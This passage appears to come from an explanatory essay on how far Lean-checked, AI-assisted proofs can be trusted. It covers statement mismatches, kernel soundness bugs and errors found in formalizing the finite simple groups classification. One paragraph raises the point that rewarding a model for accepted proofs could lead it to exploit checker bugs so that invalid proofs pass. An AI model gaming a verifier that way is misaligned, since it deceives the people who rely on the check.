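Smaller differences are harder to spot. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well models compare formal statements with the originals, gives an example from the same release. One manuscript requires a particular geometric object to be two-dimensional, and the formal version omits this requirement, as its documentation acknowledges. Such an omission makes a theorem stronger if the requirement was an assumption, but weaker if it was part of the conclusion about the object the theorem constructs.

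#### A true theorem with an unchecked argument

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof therefore does not verify the written argument.

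They also proved that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. Those texts include very strange ones, so the result does not show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who considers mistakes in a theorem's statement serious but is less worried about differences in the argument. This seems right for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method or reuse a step also needs the written argument to be right.

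*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) shows that a written proof can be judged incorrect even when the Lean code submitted with it is complete. Evaluators judged 49% of the written proofs correct when the code had no unproved statements, compared with 11% when the code assumed some statement without proof. The difference may be partly because stronger entrants were more likely to complete their code.

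#### How people check the statement

To check the formal version of the theorem underlying MIP* = RE, a result about what can be verified with the help of quantum physics, the team and an author of the original paper read the theorem's statement and all the definitions it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. This is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it can still be a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, before any attempt at a proof.

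Software can narrow down what people need to read. *LeanReviewBench* describes a project on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool selected 14 of them for a person to check. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents another tool, LeanTrail, which uses a fixed program to check whether each formal statement has a complete proof and a language model to check whether the statement matches one in the paper. The second check relies on the model's judgment, so it can be wrong.

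Cole also reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches between papers and code in OpenAI's release, in work by the company Axiom Math, and across 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The group built HumanLean to produce formal proofs that are easier for people to read. Human reviewers found no mismatches in its versions of nine papers. This is encouraging, but a system that made a mistake in one paper out of five would still produce nine correct papers in a row about 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

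### When the checker itself is wrong

Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to a passage quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof had no steps marked as unproved, but it relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report.

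According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug, since fixed, let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any other statement follows. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Two independently written proof checkers protect well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each. They protect less well against someone searching for bugs. That matters for AI because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof could also reward it for finding a way to get an invalid proof accepted.

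Software around the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a very short and nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel's logic. The security firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Both of these false proofs were deliberate demonstrations, and neither bug is known to have let a false theorem into the mathematical literature. Unless a proof was designed to exploit the checker, a misleading theorem statement is probably a much greater risk than a bug in the kernel.

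### Errors in a proof that people had accepted

Human mathematicians also publish errors, and formal proof has begun to show how many. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

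In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found mostly minor errors in the published work, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They report a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and took a different approach. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

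Comparing these 34 problems with OpenAI's three withdrawals doesn't show that the model is more careful than people. Lean required Axiom's agents to justify every step they used, whereas OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code and depended on readers to find the error. A withdrawal also means that a whole paper failed, while most of the 34 problems were repairable faults within a much larger proof.

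The classification is better evidence of how much readers miss. Experts had studied and relied on these articles for decades, and the errors were still there. A count of corrections published before 2026 would have missed these errors, and a count of OpenAI's withdrawals after one day is almost certainly too low as well. Axiom's list may also be incomplete, because an agent that found an easier way around a faulty passage might not have noticed the error.

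The new proof also depends on definitions that people have yet to check. The definitions that its statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines of code, by Xena's count, and include those of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If a definition had left out a real group, the statement that the list is complete would be false, and Lean should have rejected every attempt to prove it. A definition that let in an extra group would be harder to detect this way, because a complete list can still contain something that does not belong.
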